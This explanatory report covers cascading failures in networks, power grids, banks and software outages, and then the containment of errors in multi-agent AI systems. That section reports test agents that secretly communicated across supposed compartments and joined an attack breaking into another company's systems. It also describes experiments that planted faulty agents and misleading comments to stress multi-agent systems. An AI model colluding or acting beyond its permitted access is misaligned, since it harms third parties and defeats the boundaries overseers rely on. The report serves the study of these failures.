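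The branching model treats all failures alike and uses R as an input. Three classic network models instead start from a rule for when a component fails.

| A component fails when | Where links help | Where links harm |
|---|---|---|
| Too large a share of its neighbours have failed | Many working neighbours keep it stable | With a moderate number of links, one failure can reach many fragile components |
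| Its load exceeds its capacity | Alternative routes share the load | A heavily used component sheds a large load onto others when it fails |
| Its partner in another network fails, or it loses contact with the main part of its own network | Links within a network hold it together | Dependencies between networks pass failures back and forth |

### Thresholds

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied the first rule. Each component has randomly chosen neighbours and fails once a certain share of them, the threshold φ, have failed. A cascade then develops as follows:

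1. One component fails. A neighbour with k links now has 1/k of its neighbours down, so it fails if 1/k is at least φ. If φ is 0.2, every component with five links or fewer is vulnerable to a single failure.
2. When a vulnerable component fails, it exposes its other k − 1 neighbours to the same test.
3. The cascade can spread across the network if each exposure leads to more than one new exposure on average. This average plays the part of R.

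For a random network with an average of z links per component and φ = 0.2, the condition becomes R = z · P(X ≤ 3), where X is a Poisson random variable with mean z.

| Average number of links | R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Adding links to a network first makes large cascades possible, then prevents them. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* explains why both limits exist. Below about one link per component, the network is split into separate pieces, so a failure cannot spread far. At the upper limit, components resist failure because they have so many stable neighbours. Watts found that just inside the upper limit, almost all failures stay small but a rare one spreads through nearly the whole network. A long record without a large failure is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe.

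Unlike threshold cascades, infections always spread more easily when links are added, because each link is another chance to catch the disease. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that the two models share a critical value of 1 divided by the average number of links. An infection spreads widely when its transmission rate is above that value, and a threshold cascade does so when φ, the fraction of failed neighbours needed to make a component fail, is below it. Before adding connections for safety, engineers therefore have to know whether one failed neighbour is enough to bring a component down.

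The protection from dense links also depends on the cascade starting with a single failure. If enough components fail at once, a cascade can start even where Watts's condition rules one out.

### Overload

Ten servers that share 1,000 requests a second illustrate the second rule. Each handles 100 and can handle up to 120. If one server fails, the other nine take about 111 each and keep running. If two fail, the remaining eight would need to take 125 each, so they all fail too.

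Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, applied this idea to whole networks in 2002. They assumed that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and that a node's load L is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node has a capacity of

C = (1 + α)L

where α is the spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new paths, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too.

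In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes had very many links, random failures did little damage. But disabling a single heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others at 20% spare capacity, and still shrank the largest connected part of the network by over 20% at 100% spare capacity. A network in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascades at 5% spare capacity, whether the first node failed at random or by attack.

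Uneven load is therefore the main danger in this model. More links reduce the damage, but Motter and Lai note that cost limits how many a real network can have. They tested a map of the western US power grid, where losing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part by more than half, even with double the normal capacity. That result is only suggestive, because the model sends load along the shortest path, while electricity divides among all available lines according to their physical properties.

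In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter found that deliberately removing selected nodes or links after the initial failure, before the overloads spread, drastically reduces the size of the cascade. Grid operators do something similar when they disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint of work published in 2010) models two random networks in which every node depends on exactly one partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

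Suppose some power stations fail. The computers that depend on them go down, which breaks the computer network into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece stop working, so the power stations that depend on them fail, and the grid breaks up further. The process continues until both networks settle or nothing useful is left.

If each node has an average of four links within its own network, a single network keeps a main connected part until 75% of its nodes have failed. With two interdependent networks, that part is lost once about 39% have failed. A single network shrinks gradually, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes. But the interdependent pair still has 31% of its nodes working just before its limit and almost none just beyond it, so operators who watch the share of working nodes would get little warning.

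Hubs, the nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failures, but they lose this benefit in the interdependent pair. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, which is easily cut off. For the same average number of links, a network with large hubs also has more of these poorly connected nodes.

One-to-one dependence is an extreme assumption. A power station with a manual control room can run for a while without its computer, and a computer centre with a generator can run without the grid. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers partial dependence. When few enough nodes depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual again, so backups for only some nodes can change how the whole system fails.

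### Banks, small shocks and large ones

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that links between banks can make a financial system safer by dividing losses among many banks, or less safe by passing losses from one bank to another, depending on the size of the shock. Economists had disagreed for years about which effect these links have.

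In their model, n banks lend to one another. Each normally earns a and must first pay v to senior creditors such as depositors, which leaves a surplus of a − v. One bank then suffers a loss. If it can't repay other banks in full, they lose money too and may fail in turn. The critical size of the loss is

n(a − v)

which is the total surplus in the system.

For example, suppose ten banks each have a surplus of 10 and owe other banks 200. The table shows how many fail when one bank suffers an initial loss, including that bank.

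| Original loss | Every bank owes all the others equally | Each bank owes only the next in a ring | Two fully linked groups of five, with no debts between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 120 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When the loss is 75, the first bank absorbs 10 with its own surplus and passes on 65. In the fully linked system, nine creditors share the 65 and can each absorb their part, about 7. In the ring, a single creditor takes the whole 65, absorbs 10, fails and passes on 55. The losses stop only after seven banks have failed. When the loss is 120, the nine creditors in the fully linked system would each lose about 12, more than their surplus, so every bank fails. Separate groups limit the failures to five banks in that case, but they do much worse than the fully linked system when the loss is 75.

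The separate groups protect the other banks partly because the depositors of the failed banks bear more of the loss. Whether that is an improvement depends on who the system is supposed to protect. The choice between the two designs also depends on how often large shocks happen, which can't be derived from the model.

The critical size is lower when several shocks hit at once. If two of the ten banks suffer equal losses at the same time, the limit for each falls from 100 to 50. Shared causes of failure are therefore dangerous in a densely linked system even when each loss looks manageable.

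The result depends on how debt works. A bank pays its creditors in full until it runs out of money, and then they suddenly take losses. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with their earlier models of supply between industries, where effects add up smoothly and a ring is as stable as any other network whose members are all equally connected. Before applying the result to another kind of system, engineers need to check that its components also absorb small disturbances completely and pass on large ones.

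Banks can't be relied on to choose the safest network. In a working paper, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) showed that banks consider how their failure would affect their direct creditors but ignore the effects on the rest of the network. This is a reason for a regulator to look at the network as a whole.

### Are serious accidents inevitable?

Network models leave out the people who run the system. Two schools of thought in sociology disagree about how much those people can do.

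Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have complex interactions, so small failures combine in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Safety devices can increase the risk because they add parts that can interact with the rest.

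Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the safety records of these "high-reliability organisations" to how people worked. Crews reported small errors, trained constantly, kept backups, and let the person with the most relevant knowledge make urgent decisions, whatever their rank.

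Both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe plant just hasn't had its accident yet, and the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls and thought Perrow's theory fitted them better, but an optimist could point out that none led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

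A fair test would compare organisations that use the same technology but follow different practices. Better practices should make little difference to the rate of serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems if Perrow is right, and a large difference if the Berkeley researchers are. Because almost any system looks complex after it has failed, researchers would have to rate each system's complexity and coupling before looking at its accident record.

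Such a test would need a great deal of data. If one group of plants had a serious accident every 1,000 plant-years and another had one every 500, researchers would need more than 20,000 plant-years from each group to detect the difference reliably. Near misses are more common, but careful organisations report more of them, so the safest plants could have the most reports.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

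At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity grid operators. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows across the grid swung back and forth in two episodes, and the trouble started with the operators' successful response. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, they calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages.

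Power plants normally help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they produced less, regardless of the voltage. Around 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and voltage began to climb.

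| Time | Generation lost |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW in several provinces |

Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage further, which made more plants disconnect to protect themselves. The losses grew by factors of about 2.0 and 1.3, so R was above 1 if each group of disconnections caused the next. This estimate is rough because some plants may have disconnected for other reasons. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that investigators still did not know why the Badajoz plants had tripped.

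The overload model does not fit this event, since lines carried too little power. A threshold model comes closer, but plants responded to a voltage rise across a wide area, not to the number of failed neighbours. The event also involved the kind of mutual dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled, because plants needed an acceptable voltage to stay connected and the grid needed the plants to maintain that voltage.

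The usual defences failed for the same reason. Automatic systems disconnected customers as intended, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines even more, so it can do little against excessive voltage. Spain also had equipment called shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but about 42% of that capacity was not connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch it on by hand. According to the trade site Digital Substation, calculations that morning had shown that Spain's grid met a common safety rule. The rule requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component, but it did not cover a series of losses with a shared trigger.

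Connections between grids spread the blackout and later helped with recovery. No generators in Portugal disconnected until 12:33:18, yet the whole country lost power seconds later because its grid was tied to Spain's. The lines to France then disconnected automatically, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain independently failed, so operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas.

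#### What the blackout says about the two theories

Perrow's supporters can cite the speed of the collapse, in which more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation was lost in 78 seconds. They can also cite the operators' actions, which solved one problem but unintentionally made another worse. No weakness would have caused the blackout on its own.

But many of the weaknesses were visible beforehand. Some plants had protection settings that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Several conventional plants failed to provide the required voltage control and faced no financial penalty. A 2024 incident in southeast Europe had similar root causes. EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other in 2025, although two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored its review. The kind of organisation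 the Berkeley group described would have examined each of these signs closely. The panel's simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. That doesn't refute Perrow's claim that some other combination of failures would eventually have caused an accident.

The outage also revived a political argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel's findings give limited support to either side. Renewable plants controlled voltage in a way that made the cascade worse, but this resulted from Spanish rules and the plants' settings, which engineers can change. More of the heavy spinning machinery found in conventional plants would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of Europe.

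### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The main public investigation is CrowdStrike's own *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), so its account of management decisions warrants more caution than its account of the code.

CrowdStrike's software checks activity on a computer against patterns that the company sends out frequently. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never read the missing value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value in that field, and the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Because the program ran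 in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

Several checks missed the mistake. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the last field. A separate validation program checked the new patterns as if computers would supply 21 values. The earlier updates had worked, which made the pattern type look safe. The fault was in ordinary configuration data and code, not in the AI models in CrowdStrike's product.

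The crashes spread directly from one source to many machines. In the branching model, R between computers was close to zero and there were millions of initial failures. Disconnecting the computers from one another would not have saved any that had already received the file. This is a common-cause failure, the kind that the beta factor describes in redundant equipment.

The best protection against this kind of failure is to release updates gradually. CrowdStrike had not released this type of update in stages, but now does. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have failed before anyone stopped the release. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but that did not repair computers that were already stuck restarting. The number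 of working Windows installations did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

Diversity in operating systems limited the damage. Linux and macOS computers did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* confirms. An airline that ran some essential systems on Linux would still have had those systems, unless they needed data from a crashed Windows computer.

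A second stage of the outage resembled a cascade. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported that the crashes affected under 1% of Windows devices but caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations. The disruption spread from the computers to the services that depended on them, and then to the people who depended on those services. The number of failed machines is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

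The CrowdStrike outage is an awkward case for Perrow's theory. Updates that reach every customer at once are tightly coupled, but the company loosened that coupling within weeks by changing its release process. Coupling can result from a decision that managers can reverse, as well as from the technology itself.

### What the simple models leave out

Both events started from conditions that the models leave out. A standard simulation begins with one or a few random failures in a network whose structure stays fixed. In Spain, operators had changed the network minutes earlier, and voltage was already rising in many places. The CrowdStrike fault had been present for five months before one update activated it on millions of machines.

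The models also depend on a complete map of the system's connections. Small rooftop solar systems in Spain disconnected as voltage rose, but grid operators could not see or control most of them. A company that maps its software suppliers may likewise miss a shared component several steps up the supply chain.

Watts's model also doesn't show how quickly a cascade spreads. It shows whether a cascade can cross the network, but not whether that takes seconds or weeks, which determines whether people can respond. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) notes that the model concentrates on sudden cascades from a single trigger, while some real behaviour spreads in other ways, including through people who adopt it without influence from neighbours. All three network models also leave out repair. A component that fails stays failed, so they can't be used to distinguish a system that recovers in an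 hour from one that takes ten days.

These models treat each component as either working or failed, so they leave out the most important case for software, a component that keeps running but produces wrong output. After the records update, the triage model kept producing believable scores, and the queue, the nurses and the doctors acted on them. Connected systems can often detect that a computer has crashed, but a plausible wrong answer can pass through every link without triggering a threshold, an overload or a disconnection.

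## Containing failures in decentralised and multi-agent AI

Plausible wrong answers are a particular problem in systems built from AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using tools or working with other systems. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass each other their results, usually as ordinary text. For example, a hospital could replace its triage model with four agents that summarise a patient's record, score urgency, order tests and assign beds, respectively. Using more agents gives the hospital more chances to catch a mistake, but also increases the number of steps at which one can occur.

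### How errors add up in a chain

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with a probability of

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

If a check after each step repairs nine in ten errors, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the task succeeds 96% of the time.

| Steps | Success without checks | Success with checks |
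|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

These figures assume that the check never spoils correct outputs. If it spoils 0.5% of them, the 20-step task succeeds only 87% of the time. If it spoils more than about 1.8%, the task succeeds more often without the check.

The checker must also make different mistakes from the agent it checks, which is doubtful when both run on similar models. If the checker misses half of all errors because it would make the same ones, and repairs 90% of the rest, the success rate over 20 steps is about 80%.

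The calculation can overstate the risk of failure, because a later agent may ignore or correct an earlier mistake. Developers therefore have to test the complete chain as well as its steps.

### Compartments, circuit breakers and limits

Engineers have several ways to limit how far a failure travels, and most are older than AI agents.

Compartments limit how far a failure can spread. The hospital could run separate agents for each of its ten wards, with separate memories, passwords and task queues. A corrupted memory in one ward would then affect about a tenth of the patients. However, an agent in one ward could not learn from a problem already discovered by an agent in another. Compartments also do not contain faults in something they all share, such as the records system.

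A circuit breaker stops one component from calling another that keeps failing. If 5 of the last 20 requests to the scoring agent fail, the breaker opens and the bed agent uses the paper protocol's order. After a minute, the breaker lets one trial request through and closes again if that request succeeds. An ordinary breaker counts crashes and late replies, so it would have stayed closed throughout the triage failure, because the scores arrived on time but were wrong. The hospital would have to connect the breaker to a monitor that detects suspicious data, such as the one that counts blank breathing rates.

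A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If an agent that assigns hospital beds can move at most 10 patients an hour and staff notice a fault within two hours, it can move at most 20 patients wrongly. But ten agents with that limit can move 200 patients in the same two hours, so the hospital also needs a limit on the total.

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its job requires. The summarising agent needs to read patients' records but not change them, so it gets no write permission and cannot turn its mistakes into official entries that every other agent will rely on.

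All of these measures depend on boundaries that hold in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. A safety case that treated each agent as a separate compartment would have relied on a false assumption.

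### Agreement when some components are faulty

Sometimes separate components have to reach one decision even though some of them are unreliable. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied the worst case in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which a faulty component can send different messages to different recipients. To tolerate f faulty nodes, they showed, a system needs at least

3f + 1

nodes in total, which means four nodes for one faulty node and seven for two.

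Three nodes are too few to tolerate even one faulty node. Suppose node A tells B to release a bed and tells C to hold it. B then tells C that A's instruction was "release". C would see the same messages if A had told both of them to hold the bed and B were misreporting it, so C cannot tell which node is faulty. With a fourth node, B, C and D can compare what A told them and follow the majority. If A is faulty, the other three still all do the same thing. If one of those three is faulty, the other two still follow A's real instruction.

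The rule assumes that nodes cannot prove who sent a message. Digital signatures reduce the number of nodes required if messages arrive on time, but not if messages can be delayed indefinitely.

Byzantine agreement makes the working nodes act consistently, but it does not check whether their decision is correct. If four copies of a triage model all receive a false breathing rate of 16, they can follow the procedure perfectly and still agree on the wrong score. Here f is the number of faulty nodes, and an error shared by all four copies makes them all faulty at once.

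Suppose each node is wrong in 5% of decisions. The table shows how often more nodes are wrong than the system can tolerate.

| | Four nodes | Seven nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| A fifth of each node's errors affect all nodes | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Identical copies that always err together | 5% | 5% |

Extra copies therefore protect well against a broken server or a corrupted message, but poorly against a mistake the model has learned.

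### What one faulty agent does to a group

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions to make it commit subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o on four tasks: 164 short programming problems, 50 trick arithmetic questions, 100 translations and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers.

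Average scores, out of 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent judges or directs others that can also talk among themselves. They fell by 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, and does not explain the discrepancy.

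The comparison may also be biased towards hierarchies. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones were tested only on the programming task, which suffered most from errors, while both hierarchical systems were tested on all four tasks. In the hierarchies, the faulty agent was a debater or a solver, never the judge.

Huang and colleagues found that errors do more harm in agents that assign work than in agents that carry it out. In a simulated software company, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

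A faulty agent cut one linear system's programming score from 76.2 to 43.3, but checks reversed most of the drop. Telling every agent to challenge the work it received raised the score to 70.7, while an inspector that reviewed all messages raised it to 74.4 alone. Using both raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Programming suits such checks because agents can often spot errors from the code itself, but simple tricks could still mislead them, such as a comment stating that someone had already corrected the bug.

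In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how the position of an error affects its spread. They planted a false statement in two systems, each with a supervisor and several workers, and measured the share of agents that came to rely on it.

| System | Error starts with the supervisor | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

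A supervisor therefore contains most of its workers' errors but spreads its own to every other agent. In a wider test of six systems, the researchers gave the first agent in each system an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

Xie and colleagues estimate the risk of such a spread as

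βρ(A) / δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from another agent in one round, and δ is the chance that it later drops the claim. The term ρ(A) measures how strongly the network's links amplify the claim, and equals 4 for five agents that all read one another's messages. A claim tends to spread if the result is above 1, much as a cascade grows when R is above 1. With the values fitted for systems where all agents communicate, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the result for five agents is about 59. The agents hardly ever dropped a false claim, so better correction would reduce the risk more reliably than removing a few links.

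In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the formula predicts no spread even though an error can still pass to every later agent.

### Five arrangements on longer tasks

The largest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A single agent competed with four kinds of group:

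- independent agents, whose answers a final step simply joined together
- a central arrangement, in which an orchestrator directed the others and checked their work
- a peer-to-peer arrangement, in which agents debated until they agreed
- a hybrid of the central and peer-to-peer arrangements

Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget. The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the six sets of tasks, and the relative change in that rate with a group of agents.

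| Task | One agent | Central | Peer-to-peer | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the planning game, each move depends on the last, and the groups used their budget discussing steps that a single agent carried out. On the sixth set, computer administration, the central arrangement lost 19.2% and independent agents gained 1.7%. The average effect of using a group was close to zero.

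The paper's best-known figures are for "error amplification": 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer-to-peer, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for central control. The researchers estimated them from the text the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figures do not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because the main experiments used no more than four agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which discusses the same figures, proves that if a single agent fails with probability p, a group of n such agents fails at most n times as often.

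The differences in failure rates are small. Averaged over all tasks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, the peer-to-peer groups 47.7%, the central groups 46.3% and the independent groups 37.0%. The independent groups failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, while the peer-to-peer and central groups failed about as often as a single agent. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

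Their best-supported finding is that groups help less when a single agent is already good. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. That may not hold for an organisation willing to pay for extra checking, because with equal computing budgets, every message between agents left less computing for the task.

### Failures that begin between agents

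*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure, based on human experts' study of 150 records of multi-agent runs. A language model then used these categories to label more than 1,600 runs of seven systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

System design problems, such as unclear roles, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misunderstandings between agents accounted for 32.3%, and missing or inadequate checks for 23.5%. Two redesigns, which improved instructions and checks, raised success by only 9.4% and 15.6% and left most of the failures in place.

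Discussion between AI agents can introduce errors as well as remove them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. Most of the failures came from how the agents reached agreement or tried to recover, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many appeared just after agents first saw one another's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. Because the collection contains only failures, it doesn't show how often discussion corrected a wrong answer.

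More capable models may not solve this problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. The paper attributes this to stronger models giving more persuasive reasons, whether or not their conclusions are right.

Information also gets lost on the way up a hierarchy. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses records of real research agents to estimate that each additional tier passes on only about 54% of the findings it receives. The estimate combines two losses: an agent that received a single search result used or mentioned it in its next step only 57% of the time, and about one in sixteen instructions between agents went off target.

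In return, the top agent sees less material that could mislead it. Given 400 findings, a lone agent has to read them all, while the top agent in a two-tier system reads about 20 summaries. This trade-off is risky for triage because a summary that omits "fainted twice this morning" can cause a serious decision error even if everything in it is true.

The 54% figure is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed hierarchy, because it counts every search result that an agent ignores as a loss, even though many search results should be ignored.

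### Where the findings conflict

Hierarchies appeared resilient when Huang and colleagues put errors in workers, but fragile when Xie and colleagues put errors in supervisors as well. This difference in where the errors were placed explains much of the conflict between the two results.

Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on a false statement, though such an agent can still contribute to a correct result. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, counted correct final answers instead. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles.

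An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The shared error did more damage with every model and in every arrangement. In one group where all the agents communicated, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

This is another form of the triage failure, in which one false field reaches every agent at once. It suggests that an organisation should find out what its agents share before spending much time choosing between a hierarchy and a debate.

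None of these 2026 experiments repeats an earlier one with the same systems and tasks, so they are weaker support than replications would be. Single results also need caution. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) ran the same programming teams twice with identical instructions, and the results varied widely on tasks that left the agents free to organise themselves. In one case, teams of eight agents worked on an average of 18 files per run in the first session and about 4 in the second.

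#### How closely the tests resemble real use

Short programming problems and Wikipedia questions are poor tests of how well AI agents would run a hospital department or a bank. Kim, Gu and colleagues used more realistic tasks, including real software faults and financial filings, but they used only 20 examples each for software repair and computer administration. For those two tasks, the result for any one combination was typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

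The planted faults are also unusual because, by default, Huang and colleagues altered every message from the faulty agent and a fifth of the lines in each. A real agent that is right 98% of the time gives other agents much less reason to distrust it. The experiments measured wrong answers but not how much harm each would do, and most of the models have since been replaced. These results are therefore better evidence of how errors spread than of how often a current product will fail.

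### Central control or decentralisation

The case for central control is that someone must be able to see the whole system and stop it. A supervisor can compare several answers, keep a single log and limit the total number of actions. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' tests, agents left out information they needed in 8.3% of cases under central control, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

The argument against central control is that the supervisor can fail too. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, says that central control keeps planning consistent but warns of a single point of failure as the number of agents grows.

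How much this matters depends on where errors start. Suppose a supervisor directs nine workers and errors spread as they did in LangGraph, where an error from the supervisor reached all agents and an error from a worker reached 9.7% of them. If each of the ten agents is equally likely to start an error, an error reaches about 19% of the agents on average. If half of all errors start with the supervisor, perhaps because it has the hardest task, the average is 55%.

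Supporters of decentralisation want a system in which no agent is essential. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that take no orders and share their findings in a common database. Performance kept improving as the group grew, up to 128 agents. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step, the group lost only what that agent would have contributed, because no other agent was waiting for it.

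But that agent returned only error messages, which is the easiest kind of failure to contain. The test doesn't show what would happen if an agent filled the database with believable falsehoods. All the other agents could read them, which would make the database a shared input of the kind that did so much damage in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a network of a given size can have enough links to be reliable but few enough to keep errors from spreading. It also notes that debate between agents does not consistently beat a simple vote, so the extra communication may add risk without a matching benefit.

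An organisation can centralise some functions and leave others local. The hospital could give one component the power to stop any agent and limit its actions, while each ward keeps its own data and a paper protocol that works without that component. The component can be simple, conventional software because it doesn't need to plan the agents' work. A mistaken stop would still be harmful, so staff would need to be able to reverse it quickly.

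### What standards cover so far

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for multi-agent systems, because its duty of resilience covers errors arising from interaction with "other systems". This clearly includes an agent that receives a false summary from another company's agent. The article doesn't require compartments, circuit breakers or any limit on how far an error may spread, and it mentions redundancy without requiring the redundant parts to fail independently.

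The article also applies to each high-risk system, but when a group combines agents from several suppliers, it may be unclear where one system ends and the next begins. Testing the agents separately is not enough. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group can fail in ways its members do not, and that updating one model can change the behaviour of the whole group. It recommends retesting any agent after a software update.

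In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, whose subjects include agent security, identity and communication protocols. Identity matters for containment because a hospital, for example, can't restrict or switch off one agent if several use the same login. Measurement is less advanced. Raza and colleagues note that NIST's risk framework and the ISO/IEC standards typically don't prescribe a common set of operational measures that extends to multi-agent systems.

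Finance has more specific rules about shared dependencies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before they sign a contract for an important function, they must consider whether they are becoming too dependent on one supplier, and they need a plan for leaving the supplier they choose. European financial authorities can designate a supplier as critical to the sector and oversee it directly.

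By comparing banks' registers, supervisors can see a risk that no single bank can see. If ten banks each buy a fraud detection agent from a different company, each choice may look reasonable, but the registers could reveal that all ten companies rely on the same cloud service.

DORA was written for technology services in general, and supervisors who know only the suppliers of AI systems would miss some of what those systems have in common. Ten agents could run on different clouds and still use the same model, or use different models that make the same mistakes. To find this dependence, supervisors would also need to know which model and version each agent uses and test the agents on the same difficult cases.
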